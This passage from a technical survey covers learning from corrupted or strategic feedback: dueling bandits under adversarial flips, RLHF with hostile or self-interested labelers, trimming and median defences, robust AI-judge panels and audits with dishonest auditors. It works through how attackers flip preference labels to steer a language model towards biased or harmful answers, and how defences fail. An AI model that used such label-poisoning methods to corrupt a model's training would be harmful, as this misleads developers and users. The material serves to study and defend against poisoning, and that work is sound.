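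The highest possible regret is 2,000,000, from showing Z twice in every round. A tolerance of √T, here 1,000, only doubles the regret guarantee for clean data, but it covers just 0.1% of the replies, and that share shrinks as T grows. A company that wants protection against 1% has to accept a regret guarantee of 33,000 even if all its raters are honest.

### Good results on clean data leave a learner exposed

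He and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for numerical rewards. If a learner's regret on clean data is never more than R, a corruption budget of order R/d can force regret of order T. For a nearly optimal learner, R is about d√T, so the critical budget is of order √T. Di and colleagues cite this theorem without proving it again for comparisons, but the three answers show that the argument also applies to comparisons.

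Suppose a learner's regret on clean data is at most 6,000, the figure for a tolerance of 1,000. Each round in which it shows Z adds at least 1 point to its regret, so it shows Z in at most 6,000 rounds on average. Therefore, with probability at least one half, it shows Z in no more than 12,000 rounds.

Now suppose that Z's score is really 2, making it the best answer by far. Z should beat X 73% of the time and Y 80% of the time. The adversary flips enough of Z's wins to reduce these figures to 27% and 35%, exactly what the learner would observe if Z's score were 0. This takes a flip in at most 46% of the comparisons with Z, or about 5,500 flips in 12,000 rounds. The learner can't distinguish the two situations, so at least half of the time it again shows Z in no more than 12,000 rounds and loses at least 2 points in each of the other 988,000, a total of almost two million. A budget of 6,000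 flips, or 0.6% of all replies, is therefore enough to cause this loss.

With d options, the regret R limits the total number of times the learner can show inferior options, so at least one of them appears only about R/d times. The adversary needs to lie only about that option, which is why d appears in the theorem.

A learner can protect itself by continuing to test options that look bad. If its clean regret may reach 33,000, the same attack takes about 31,000 flips. He et al. likewise note that a learner with clean regret of order T^0.75 (about 32,000 here) might withstand budgets above √T.

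The median of numerical scores avoids this trade-off because the ratings arrive regardless of the results so far. A dueling learner gets evidence about Z only by including it in a comparison, and it must do so rarely to keep regret low on clean data.

### A bound that needs no knowledge of C

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, nevertheless give an algorithm that doesn't need C. They consider K fixed options, one of which beats each of the others more than half the time. They measure regret in win probabilities: a round costs the average of the best option's chances of beating the two options shown, minus one half. Showing Y and Z costs 0.165 on this scale. If Δ_k is the best option's chance of beating option k, minus one half, the expected regret is at most

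sum over the other options of (4 log T + 12)/Δ_k + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C

where Δ_min is the smallest of the Δ_k. For X, Y and Z with T = 1,000,000, this is about 1,050 + 2C. An earlier bound by Agarwal and colleagues has a corruption term of order K²C/Δ_min, or about 91C in this example.

The algorithm runs two copies of an ordinary bandit learner against each other. Each copy draws an option at random, favouring those that have done well, and counts a defeat by the other copy's option as a loss. If it had a 1% chance of drawing the losing option, it counts the loss 100 times to make up for the rounds in which it didn't draw that option.

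This is consistent with the theorem of He and colleagues, because Saha and Gaillard assume a weaker adversary and count corruption differently. Their C includes every altered result between the best option and another one, whether or not the learner shows that pair. Their proof also requires the adversary to choose its alterations before the learner draws its options. To hide Z as in the attack above, such an adversary would have to alter Z's results against both X and Y throughout, which would bring C to about 910,000 over a million rounds. The bound would then be far above the highest possible regret, so it would guarantee nothing.

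Di and Gu explain why it matters so much whether the adversary acts before or after the learner's draw. If the learner has a 1% chance of drawing an option, an adversary who commits in advance has to alter that option's results in about 100 rounds for the learner to see one alteration. The learner weights that one loss a hundredfold, which only makes up for the 99 alterations it never saw. An adversary who sees the draw first can wait until the learner draws the option and get the hundredfold effect from a single flip.

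Di and colleagues also mention a general method that turns an algorithm for known C into one for unknown C. This is similar to choosing among guesses for numerical scores. The method too works only if the adversary must commit before the learner chooses.

Which assumption is realistic depends on how raters get their comparisons. A hostile voter on a website sees both answers before voting, and can skip pairs that don't matter and lie only about the target. Di and colleagues consider this kind of adversary common in practice. But if a company assigns comparisons at random and doesn't let raters skip any, hostile raters can't concentrate on Z. If they make up 1% of the raters, they can falsify only about 1% of Z's comparisons, far short of the 46% the attack requires. Their voting plan is then fixed in advance, and in each of about 10,000 rounds it changes at most two results involving the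 best answer. C is therefore about 20,000 and the bound about 41,000, compared with a highest possible regret of 231,000 on this scale.

Random flips are milder still, because they never change which option is best. If 40% of replies are reversed at random, an option that would win 60% of its comparisons still wins 52%. Saha and Gaillard simulated flip rates of 20% and 40% with ten options. All the methods they tested got worse, but theirs still had the lowest regret.

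### Errors that shrink over time

Honest users can also mislead a learner if they don't yet know their own preferences. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that such users improve with experience. In round t, a user misjudges the difference between two options by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. A lower ρ means faster improvement. The total error over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ.

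It seems that learning from such users should be easier than dealing with an adversary who can use the same total at any time. Cheng and colleagues prove, however, that the regret can still be of order

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

even if the learner knows ρ. If ρ is 0.75 and the constant is 1, the error after a million rounds is only about 0.03 points, which changes a near-even win probability by less than one percentage point. Yet T^ρ is about 32,000, far more than the 1,000 from √T.

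Such small errors matter because the options in this model form a continuous range, and the score curves down smoothly from a single peak. Close to the peak, neighbouring options have nearly the same score, so a small error can hide which is better. If the error in a round is 0.03, the learner can lose about that much by choosing a slightly wrong option, and these losses add up to order T^ρ.

The bound has the same form as Di and colleagues' lower bound with C = T^ρ. Cheng and colleagues take this only as a hint that improving users are no easier to learn from than adversaries, because the two models differ. In Cheng and colleagues' model, scores are curved, and users misjudge values rather than having their replies flipped.

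They also give an algorithm that reaches this order, up to logarithmic factors. It adjusts its choice step by step using comparison results, so it doesn't have to search every option. But the learner has to know ρ, so a company would need to know how fast its users improve, which may be as hard to find out as C.

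## Training a language model on preferences from many labelers

A company that trains a chatbot on human preferences usually pools the comparisons from all its labelers and fits a single reward model to them, rather than combining several labels on one item. This fit aggregates the labels much as an average would, so it never discards one. Researchers have proposed two replacements. One takes a median over labelers, which requires many labels from each labeler but no estimate of how many labelers are bad. The other is a trimmed fit, which works without knowing who gave which label, though the company has to know what share of the labels is bad.

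### One reward model for all labelers

Liu and colleagues write the fit as choosing the reward function r that maximises

(1/N) × sum over all N comparisons of log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

In the simplest version, a reward is again a weighted sum of an answer's features, which the language model computes from the text. The fit is then an ordinary logistic regression, and at the best weights

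sum of (label − predicted probability) × (difference in features) = 0

where the label is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. The predictions must therefore match the labels on average. Every label counts equally, whoever gave it.

Suppose two labelers each compare answers A and B many times. The first prefers A 90% of the time and the second prefers B 60% of the time. A wins 65% of all comparisons, so the fitted reward model scores A 0.62 higher than B. If the second labeler exaggerates and always picks B, A wins only 45% and the model scores B 0.20 higher than A, although the first labeler's preference for A is much stronger than the second's true preference for B.

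The last step of training can magnify this shift. The company maximises the model's average score minus τ times the penalty for changing the model. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A with probability σ(gap/τ). The lie reduces A's share from 65% to 45% at τ = 1, and from 99.8% to 12% at τ = 0.1.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled training leaves every labeler exactly as well off, on average, as if the model picked a random labeler for each question and copied that labeler's choice. The theorem assumes that labelers' preferences are weighted sums of known features, that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and that the model chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities, as at τ = 1. If 10% of the labels are hostile,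 then 10% of the choices copied under that rule are hostile too. The rule is the random dictator from the yes-or-no panel, without the trimming that Guo and Kong added.

### What one labeler can gain by lying

The second labeler in the example may only want the chatbot to suit their own taste, not to sabotage it. That would make them strategic in the sense used earlier. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such labelers in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each labeler has a true set of weights for an answer's features but may label as if the weights were different.

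The paper's simplest example has two features and two possible answers. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). The first labeler cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second labeler cares only about the second feature, with weights (0, 1). If both report honestly, their average weights are (1/2, 1/2), so a scores 0.5 and b scores 0.375. A method that maximises the average reward chooses a, which is worth 0.5 to each labeler. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), the average becomes (1/2, 0), and a's score falls to 0.25 while b's stays at 0.375. The method now chooses b, which is worth 0.75 to the first labeler and nothing to the second.

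Maximising the reward of the worst-off labeler, as MaxMin-RLHF does, doesn't prevent this. If the second labeler's weights are (1/2, 1/2), the same lie by the first labeler again changes the choice from a to b.

The damage can be much larger with more labelers. Suppose ten of eleven labelers care slightly about one feature, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the eleventh cares only about a second feature. Answer a has 0.9999 of the first feature. Answer b has 0.01 of the second and 0.99995 of a third, which nobody cares about. Answer a is worth 1.00 to the labelers in total and b only 0.01. But if the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b scores 0.99995 and narrowly wins. The total benefit falls by 99%. The lie works because ten weak preferences together weigh no more than one at full strength. (Kleine Buening and colleagues print the loss in this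 case as if it were an average over labelers, but their construction gives it as a total.)

### The cost of ruling out manipulation

A strategyproof method would remove labelers' incentive to misreport their preferences, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with n labelers, no such method can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible average benefit, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats training as an election. Each labeler gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof rule with three or more potential winners is a dictatorship. A strategyproof rule that uses a lottery can also mix several dictatorships with rules that only choose between two fixed answers.

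Suppose eleven labelers have eleven different favourites but the same second choice. Any dictator picks their own favourite, which is worth about 1 in total across the labelers, while the shared second choice is worth almost 11. The rules with two fixed answers do no better, because there can be so many possible second choices that the fixed answers almost never include the shared one. The random dictator had the lowest worst-case regret on a yes-or-no question without adversaries, but it does badly here because having more than two answers allows for a compromise, which a dictator ignores.

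This is a worst case. If the labelers mostly share a favourite, a dictator usually chooses it too, and strategyproofness costs little.

### A median of the labelers' rewards

To avoid the factor of n, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each set that contains the weights behind that labeler's reports with high probability.
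3. Take the median of each weight across labelers, for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
4. Rate every possible way for the model to behave by its lowest expected reward under any of these medians, and choose the one with the highest rating.

The last step makes the algorithm cautious. It avoids behaviour that looks good only under an optimistic reading of thin data.

The main assumption is that the model can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently, within fixed limits. When the labelers' weights are known exactly, the best behaviour sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. The median is positive when most labelers want more of the feature, so with an odd number of labelers the algorithm takes a majority vote on every feature. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign, and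 a labeler who reverses the sign can only move the result away from what they want.

Without this assumption, even exact medians can be manipulated. For the same answers a and b, three labelers with weights (1, 0.3), (0.4, 1) and (0.5, 0.1) give medians of 0.5 and 0.3, so a scores 0.40 and b scores 0.375. The first labeler prefers b and can make it win by reporting a weight of 0 for the second feature, which lowers that feature's median to 0.1 and a's score to 0.30. The two features can't be chosen independently here because there are only two answers. Real features are often linked too. For example, a more thorough answer is usually longer.

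When the algorithm has to estimate the weights from m comparisons per labeler, it may get the sign of a median wrong, and a lie can then sometimes help. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most of order

c × √((d + log(n/δ))/m)

where d is the number of features. The factor c measures how well the labeler's comparisons cover all the ways the model could behave. Covering only the best behaviour isn't enough, because a lie could lead the model to behave in some other way. Labelers can't influence c, since the company chooses what they compare.

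The number of features matters most. With 11 labelers, 15 features, 5,000 comparisons each and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.06. But a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. Each labeler would have to make about 410,000 comparisons to bring the square root down to 0.1. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, fewer than 20 people together made 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, or roughly 4,000 to 6,000 each if there were 20 of them. The method is realistic for a short list of features but not for a full-sized reward model.

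Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best behaviour for the average labeler. Apart from constants, it is at most

√(d log(n/δ)/n) + c* × n√((d + log(n/δ))/m)

where c* measures how well the data cover the best behaviour. The first term comes from using a median where the goal is an average, and it shrinks as labelers are added. The second grows with the number of labelers, so each of them has to make more comparisons when others join. Doubling n requires at least four times as many comparisons per labeler to keep this term constant.

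The first term is correct only if the median of the labelers' weights approaches their average as n grows. This holds for symmetric distributions, but the proof also applies it to skewed ones. Suppose 70% of labelers want slightly longer answers (a weight of 0.1) and 30% want much shorter ones (a weight of −0.9). The average weight is −0.2 and the median is 0.1, no matter how many labelers there are. The algorithm therefore makes answers longer, although shorter ones would be better for the average labeler. The same bias moved the median of skewed scores from 6.9 to 9.

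Strategyproofness is a guarantee about labelers who act in their own interest, and a saboteur may not care about the answers. The median still offers some protection, because the median of each weight stays within the range of the honest labelers' fitted weights as long as fewer than half of the labelers are adversarial. The company needs to know which labels came from the same person, but not how many labelers are adversarial.

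### When ordinary training is nearly strategyproof

The second labeler in the first example gained by exaggerating because their honest labels were divided 60 to 40. A labeler who already picks B every time cannot exaggerate further. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues published a theorem that generalizes this observation. If every labeler always picks the answer they prefer, ordinary pooled training is strategyproof under the three assumptions given earlier.

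If labels are noisy, a labeler always gains by exaggerating their preferences. Answering as if all of them were twice as strong helps the labeler, and tripling them helps more. The gain is small, however, if labelers are decisive. In a panel of eleven, a labeler who picks their favourite 90% of the time can raise this only to 100%, which shifts the favourite's share of the pooled labels by at most 0.1/11, or 0.9 percentage points. A labeler who picks it 60% of the time can shift the share by up to 3.6 points.

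The theorem's bound on the distance between ordinary training and the strategyproof limit is

A × (average over labelers of e^(−g))

Here A is the average size of the difference in features between two answers, and g is the labeler's smallest preference gap on any question the model will be given. If all labelers are at least 99% consistent on every question, the average is at most 0.01. If each has even one question on which they are split 52 to 48, the average is 0.92 and the bound is almost uninformative. Comparisons of chatbot answers probably include many splits this close.

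The theorem also requires the model to choose with the fitted probabilities. If a company pushes its model harder towards high scores, as at τ = 0.1, a labeler has more to gain from exaggerating wherever that can reverse the sign of a gap.

In principle, the strategyproof limit can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a few people care strongly about something that the majority mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, whose preferences they described with 15 features. Some of these people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random, both under ordinary training and in the strategyproof limit.

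### Trimming the comparisons that fit worst

Altered preference labels can steer a language model towards biased or harmful answers, as Nika, Mandal and colleagues note in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026). Without a record of who gave which label, the company can't take a median over labelers, but it can still trim individual comparisons.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker sees a finished dataset and alters up to a share ε of its comparisons. The attacker may change the labels, the answers or both. The method fits the reward weights to the 1 − ε of the comparisons that they explain best. It alternates between two steps:

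1. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons whose labels are most likely under the current weights.
2. Fit new weights to these comparisons.

It stops when the fit improves by less than ε². If answers may also have been altered, it first removes comparisons with suspicious features.

On a single pair of answers, this method only ever removes votes for the less popular one. Take the earlier case in which honest labelers prefer A 90% of the time and hostile ones always choose B. With 1,000 comparisons, the fitted gaps are:

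| Actual share of hostile labels | No trimming | Trimming 5% | Trimming 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 2.89 | unlimited |
| 5% | 1.77 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 1.45 | 1.76 | 2.20 |

If the company knows the adversarial share, trimming undoes this attack completely. But if it trims 10% of clean data, it deletes all 100 votes for B, which turns a clear preference into an absolute one, and the fitted gap rises to whatever cap the company has set. This trimming is one-sided, unlike a truncated mean, which removes values from both ends.

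### Why the loss grows like ε or like √ε

The harm from the remaining corruption depends on the data's coverage, meaning which kinds of behaviour the comparisons test. Mandal and colleagues prove that if the comparisons test differences in every feature, both the error in the reward weights and the final loss in the model's performance are nearly proportional to ε.

Often the data cover only the behaviour that a good model would show, so the fitted weights may be far from the true ones in directions about which the data contain little information. The method therefore keeps every set of weights whose fit to the data is within a margin of order ε of the best, and chooses behaviour that does well under the least favourable set. Near the best fit, the quality of the fit falls with the square of the error in the predicted gaps, so a margin of order ε allows errors of order √ε.

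The first version of the algorithm for such data does worse, with a loss of order ε^(1/4), because it has to estimate the direction of improvement by trying out nearby weights. A second version computes the direction from the average features of good behaviour and has a loss of order √ε, under a different coverage condition. If 1% of comparisons are bad (ε = 0.01), the three rates ε, √ε and ε^(1/4) are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constants. To halve the loss, a company would have to cut the share of bad comparisons by a factor of 2, 4 or 16, respectively.

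*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had found the same √ε for numerical rewards with partial coverage, and left open whether a better method could reduce it. Nika and colleagues extend the results to several interacting agents, such as autonomous vehicles, each with its own preferences. The goal is an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The loss is again nearly ε with full coverage, and √ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways one agent could depart from it. Both algorithms are too slow to use because they search through all joint behaviours, so the researchers add a faster one that reaches √ε for a weaker kind of equilibrium. It is still not known whether √ε is unavoidable, since the known lower limits on the loss are proportional to ε and apply to full coverage.

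All of these preference-learning algorithms need a value for ε, which sets how many comparisons they trim and, with partial coverage, how wide a margin they allow. The guarantees still hold if that value is only an upper bound on the true share, but the guaranteed loss then depends on the bound, not the share itself.

With full coverage, Jain and colleagues' ladder of guesses could in principle replace this knowledge, because it works for any estimator whose error bound rises with the assumed share. But the bound is too loose for this to help much, because it contains the factor e^(2L + √log(1/(2δε))), where L limits the size of an answer's features. For L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, this factor is about 100, so the ladder would accept guesses that are far too low. With partial coverage, the ladder can't be used because the method has no bound on the error in the weights.

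Other methods keep all the comparisons. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds an unknown, arbitrary perturbation to the reward gap of each comparison. There are as many perturbations as labels, so the method only works if most are zero or close to it. *SquareχPO* (2025) trains the language model without a separate reward model and fits the labels by squared error. A single false label can then add only a limited amount to the total error, whereas in logistic regression the amount has no limit. The algorithm does not take the corruption level as an input. An earlier robust method of this type had a guarantee only for random flips with a known probability.

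Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in a simulated grid world. They describe fine-tuning a language model on corrupted data as an interesting but challenging next step.

### Protecting the worst outcomes

A low average loss can hide a few terrible answers. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, therefore maximise the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. Their September 2026 method learns from a stream of comparisons and, like the dueling-bandit algorithm described earlier, gives less weight to uncertain ones. In each of K rounds, a labeler compares the model's latest behaviour with a fixed reference, and the adversary has a corruption budget of C. The cumulative regret is at most of order

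(d/κ) × (√(K/α) + C/α)

if the learner knows how its environment responds to its actions. Focusing on the worst 5% multiplies the first term by 4.5 and the corruption term by 20, because an error in the reward of a bad outcome can count up to 1/α times as much as before. Over 10,000 rounds, about 100 flips make the two terms equal if all outcomes count. If only the worst 5% count, 22 flips are enough.

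The learner again needs an upper limit on C. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method had lower regret than the same method without weights. The learner gets only one label for each piece of behaviour, so it can't check a suspicious label against a second one.

### One label each or three

Most preference datasets have only one labeler per comparison. A company training a model on such a dataset can't trim any of a comparison's labels, take a majority vote, or use agreement between labelers to estimate their error rates, because no two labelers have judged the same comparison.

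On a fixed budget, collecting more labels per comparison means collecting fewer comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of one labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so 30,000 labels would cost between $3,000 and $21,000. The company could spend them on 30,000 comparisons labelled once or 10,000 labelled three times. One baseline in *Clean or Annotate* (2021) uses 12,000 examples labelled once, and the other uses 4,000 labelled three times and settled by majority vote.

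Suppose honest labelers pick the better answer 90% of the time, independently of each other, and hostile ones always pick the worse. If the company assigns the work at random, 30,000 labels buy the following:

| Plan | Different comparisons | Wrong results, all honest | Wrong results, 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 30,000 | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 2.8% | 9.5% |
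| Majority of five | 6,000 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Taking the majority of three labels halves the error rate under attack, but this doesn't make the second plan better for training. The pooled fit already averages over labels on similar comparisons, and a majority vote loses information because it treats a 2–1 result like a 3–0 result. With 10% hostile labelers, 10,000 majority votes use 30,000 labels but are worth only about 22,000 single labels for finding out which of two styles people prefer. This figure is based on how fast the chance of a wrong conclusion falls as labels accumulate. The second plan also trains the model on only a third as many different prompts.

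Majority votes also distort the strength of preferences. If honest labelers prefer A 90% of the time, A wins 97.2% of three-person majority votes, and the fitted gap rises from 2.20 to 3.55. A company that buys three labels per comparison should therefore fit the model to all three and use the vote only to look for problems.

Repeated labels are most valuable for checking the labelers, which doesn't require repeating every comparison. The company could have 21,000 comparisons labelled once and 3,000 labelled three times, which also takes 30,000 labels and covers 24,000 comparisons. If 100 labelers each give 300 labels, about 90 of each person's labels will be on comparisons that two other people also judge. With 10% of labelers hostile, an honest labeler agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 75% of the time, someone who clicks at random 50%, and someone who always picks the worse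 answer 19%. On 90 comparisons, the random error in these rates is around five percentage points, small enough to tell the three kinds of labeler apart. This check would miss a labeler who lies only about one topic, unless the company repeats enough comparisons on that topic.

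## Tests on panels whose honest members disagree

Trimming does little harm when honest reports lie close together, as they did for the image classifiers in Guo and Kong's CIFAR-10 test, but some honest panels are deeply split. Five studies from 2026 tested medians, truncated means and alternatives to them in settings the theorems don't cover. One studied AI judges, two used simulated panels (one of classifiers, the other of auditors), one combined simulated raters with real people and an AI judge, and one studied only people.

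### AI judges that sometimes fail

Companies often have language models score other models' answers, and a panel of these judges usually reports the mean of their scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaced the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. This is the ordinary median when each judge gives one score. When judges give several, the method treats each judge's scores as one point. Suppose the true scores are 2.5 and 2.5 on two scales from 0 to 5, and a faulty judge reports 0 and 5. Each score is within its scale, but the pair lies about 3.5 points from the truth, and the geometric median gives such a distant point little influence.

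The researchers had 13 openly available models score 2,100 answers from three collections, and formed panels of three. They then replaced up to half of the individual scores with one of four kinds of failure:

| Injected failure | What the faulty judge reports | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every scale | Little difference |
| Inverted scores | The mirror image of the true scores | Little difference |
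| Random extremes | The lowest or highest mark on each scale, at random | About 19% less error in one panel at a failure rate of 30% |
| Wild values | Numbers far outside the scale | Up to 540 times less error |

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that rejected impossible scores would do better than either the mean or the geometric median. On a scale from 0 to 4, the mean's typical error was 4,951 points and the geometric median's was 9.2. On panels without injected failures, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. The mean was also slightly more accurate when the injected errors scattered evenly around the truth.

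Most real failures are of the first kind. Acharya and colleagues found that the program that reads the judges' answers failed on 0.59% of them in one collection and 3.38% in another, where the rate for the smallest judge reached 33%. The program records a zero when it fails. But it can detect these failures, so a company could leave out the missing scores and wouldn't need a robust rule for this problem.

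A panel of three can tolerate only one bad score. If failures are independent, two or more judges fail together on about 0.3% of answers at a failure rate of 3.38%, but on 22% at a rate of 30%. Larger panels would help against independent failures, but they do less about the judges' ordinary errors, which are correlated. With a correlation of γ̄ between any two judges, N judges reduce random error only as much as

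N / (1 + (N − 1)γ̄)

independent ones. The measured correlations were between 0.49 and 0.71. At 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent judges, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

### Ten classifiers, five of them hostile

Some failures are deliberate. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, tested ten machine-learning classifiers that estimate the probability that a network connection is an attack. Some of the ten were hostile. They either always reported a probability of 1% or reversed the correct probability. The table shows the share of attacks that the panel missed:

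| Hostile classifiers | Truncated mean | Median | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, always 1% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 5, always 1% | 21.6% | 26.8% | 1.6% |
| 6, always 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4, reversed | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 5, reversed | 46.6% | 49.0% | 1.6% |
| 6, reversed | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1.7% |

Honest disagreement can't explain the collapse at five adversaries, because similar classifiers in the same paper had an average correlation of 0.98. The collapse occurs because five adversaries are half the panel, the share at which a median fails in theory. When five classifiers output nearly 100% and five output nearly 0%, both the truncated mean and the median are about 50%, and tiny differences determine whether the system raises an alarm.

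The learned weights hold up because they use outside information, in the form of labelled examples. Wang measures how much the panel's accuracy on these examples drops when one classifier is left out, and gives more weight to classifiers whose removal causes a larger drop. A company without labelled examples can't use the method. Even with them, it failed against six classifiers that always reported 1%. A company with labelled examples could still find one of the four good classifiers and follow it alone, so Wang's conclusion that six identical reports overwhelm any way of combining them is too strong.

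### Auditors who see different cases

In the next test, the honest members disagree widely. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, simulated 20 honest auditors checking whether a language model treats two groups alike. One model flagged 20.8% of online comments about Christians as toxic and 43.6% of those about Muslims, a gap of 22.8 percentage points. The audit counts a model as fair if the estimated gap is at most five points.

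Each auditor holds a different set of comments, much as each hospital or employer holds its own records, and reports only counts. In the main tests, at least one honest auditor in twenty saw a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up everyone's counts fixes this if all the auditors are honest, because the total covers all the comments, but dishonest ones can easily falsify the total. The researchers added between 1 and 19 adversaries who invented counts to make the model look fair, and compared several defences.

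The table shows how often the audit passed an unfair model. For the truncated mean, it gives the result for whichever trimming share (10%, 20%, 30% or 40% at each end) worked best in that comparison:

| What the model decides, and for whom | True gap, in points | Plain sum | Median | Truncated mean, best share | History check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment: Christian or Muslim | 22.8 | 95% | 42% | 47% | 0% |
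| Toxic comment: Christian or Jewish | 19.0 | 99% | 33% | 32% | 0% |
| Toxic comment: Black or White | 6.0 | 97% | 68% | 73% | 78% |
| Nurse: man or woman | 27.2 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Physician: woman or man | 14.8 | 97% | 46% | 48% | 0% |
| Teacher: man or woman | 6.3 | 100% | 20% | 25% | 9% |

In the comparison of Christians and Muslims, even the best trimming share failed in 47% of the runs, and the usual share of 20% failed in 63%. An auditor would have to know the true gap to pick the best share. The good results for nurses are partly luck, because with up to 16 adversaries the attack moved the median in a way that exaggerated the gap instead of hiding it.

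A truncated mean that discards enough reports stays within the range of the honest ones, but this guarantee means little when honest reports range from a large gap in one direction to a gap in the other, because that range includes an estimate of no gap. On the toxicity data, the median and the truncated mean with a share of 20% were on average further from the truth than the plain sum. When Biswas and colleagues gave all auditors nearly the same mix of cases, the median's error fell below three points. In their physician comparison, the median passed the unfair model in 15% of runs without adversaries and the truncated mean in 20%, because both rules give a small, unusual set of cases as much weight as a large one.

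The history check in the last column doesn't compare auditors with each other. It splits the audit into rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. If they differ by S standard deviations, the new counts get a weight of

1 / (1 + S)²

so a difference of three standard deviations reduces the weight to 1/16. An honest auditor with unusual cases has the same unusual cases in every round and keeps a reasonable weight. The simulated adversaries kept changing their counts to cancel out the honest ones, which exposed them.

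An adversary who lies consistently could probably defeat this check. In a single-round version of the first comparison, two adversaries were enough to make the model look fair by reporting only harmless comments about Muslims. If they spread the same invented counts evenly over all the rounds, they would rarely contradict their own earlier reports. Biswas and colleagues reply that a consistent attacker can no longer react to the honest reports, but these two adversaries would not need to react to them.

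### A separate model for each rater

A Dawid–Skene table of error rates is another way to judge raters by their own record. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, extend such tables to comparisons in which a rater can choose A, B or a tie. They also show every pair of answers to the AI judges in both orders, to test whether a judge favours the answer shown first.

One test used 1,000 artificial comparisons with two simulated human raters and two simulated AI judges, and then added a rater who always answers A. The method isolated this rater, estimating a probability of nearly 100% that it would answer A whatever the true answer was. The average uncertainty about the comparisons barely changed, from 0.8176 to 0.8177. The error in the simulated expert's estimated table of answer probabilities fell from 0.065 to 0.048.

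Adversaries who always give the same label are about the easiest to catch, because their labels contain no information about the answer. The test doesn't cover raters who build up a good record and then lie about a few targets.

Zhang and colleagues also used real ratings from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. They converted the scores into 1,000 comparisons and tried to predict each person's choices from those of the other seven. A majority vote predicted 64.7% of the crowdworkers' choices but only 44.8% of the experts', which is no better than always guessing B, the most common choice in the data. When BayesJudge also used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, an AI judge, it predicted 65.3% of the experts' choices but only 42.3% of the crowdworkers'. No method was best for both groups.

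As far as anyone knows, no rater on this panel was adversarial. The experts and crowdworkers seem to have judged the summaries by different standards, and the larger group wins any vote that splits by group. If all three experts prefer A and all five crowdworkers prefer B, a truncated mean with k′ = 3 discards every expert's choice and returns B.

### People who contradict themselves

A company might prefer to remove raters who contradict themselves, since this doesn't penalise anyone for disagreeing with the panel. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied what such a filter does to ratings by people. In one of their two datasets, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. In 36% of 673 cases, the same person had rated similar prompts at least 15 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems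 and 0 to a reworded version of it. In the other dataset, PRISM, somebody rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the prompts. The filter made the panel stricter because the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a company can't easily avoid such raters when it recruits.

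Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the new labels are better and whether filtering would improve a reward model. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be an effect of the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything above 90 can rarely give two prompts ratings 15 points apart. Four of the seven pairs of prompts also contained a real difference in harm, so some of the gaps were justified. Inconsistency was also too common to be a good sign of bad faith, as the median rater in PluriHarms had such gaps on 37% of the similar pairs.

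The researchers argue that some of these answers express no preference, while others depend on what a person happens to notice at the time. They want developers to check for such answers before deciding how to combine labels. But even raters who are each perfectly consistent can disagree with one another, and then somebody has to decide how much weight to give the minority's labels.

### What the raters are there for

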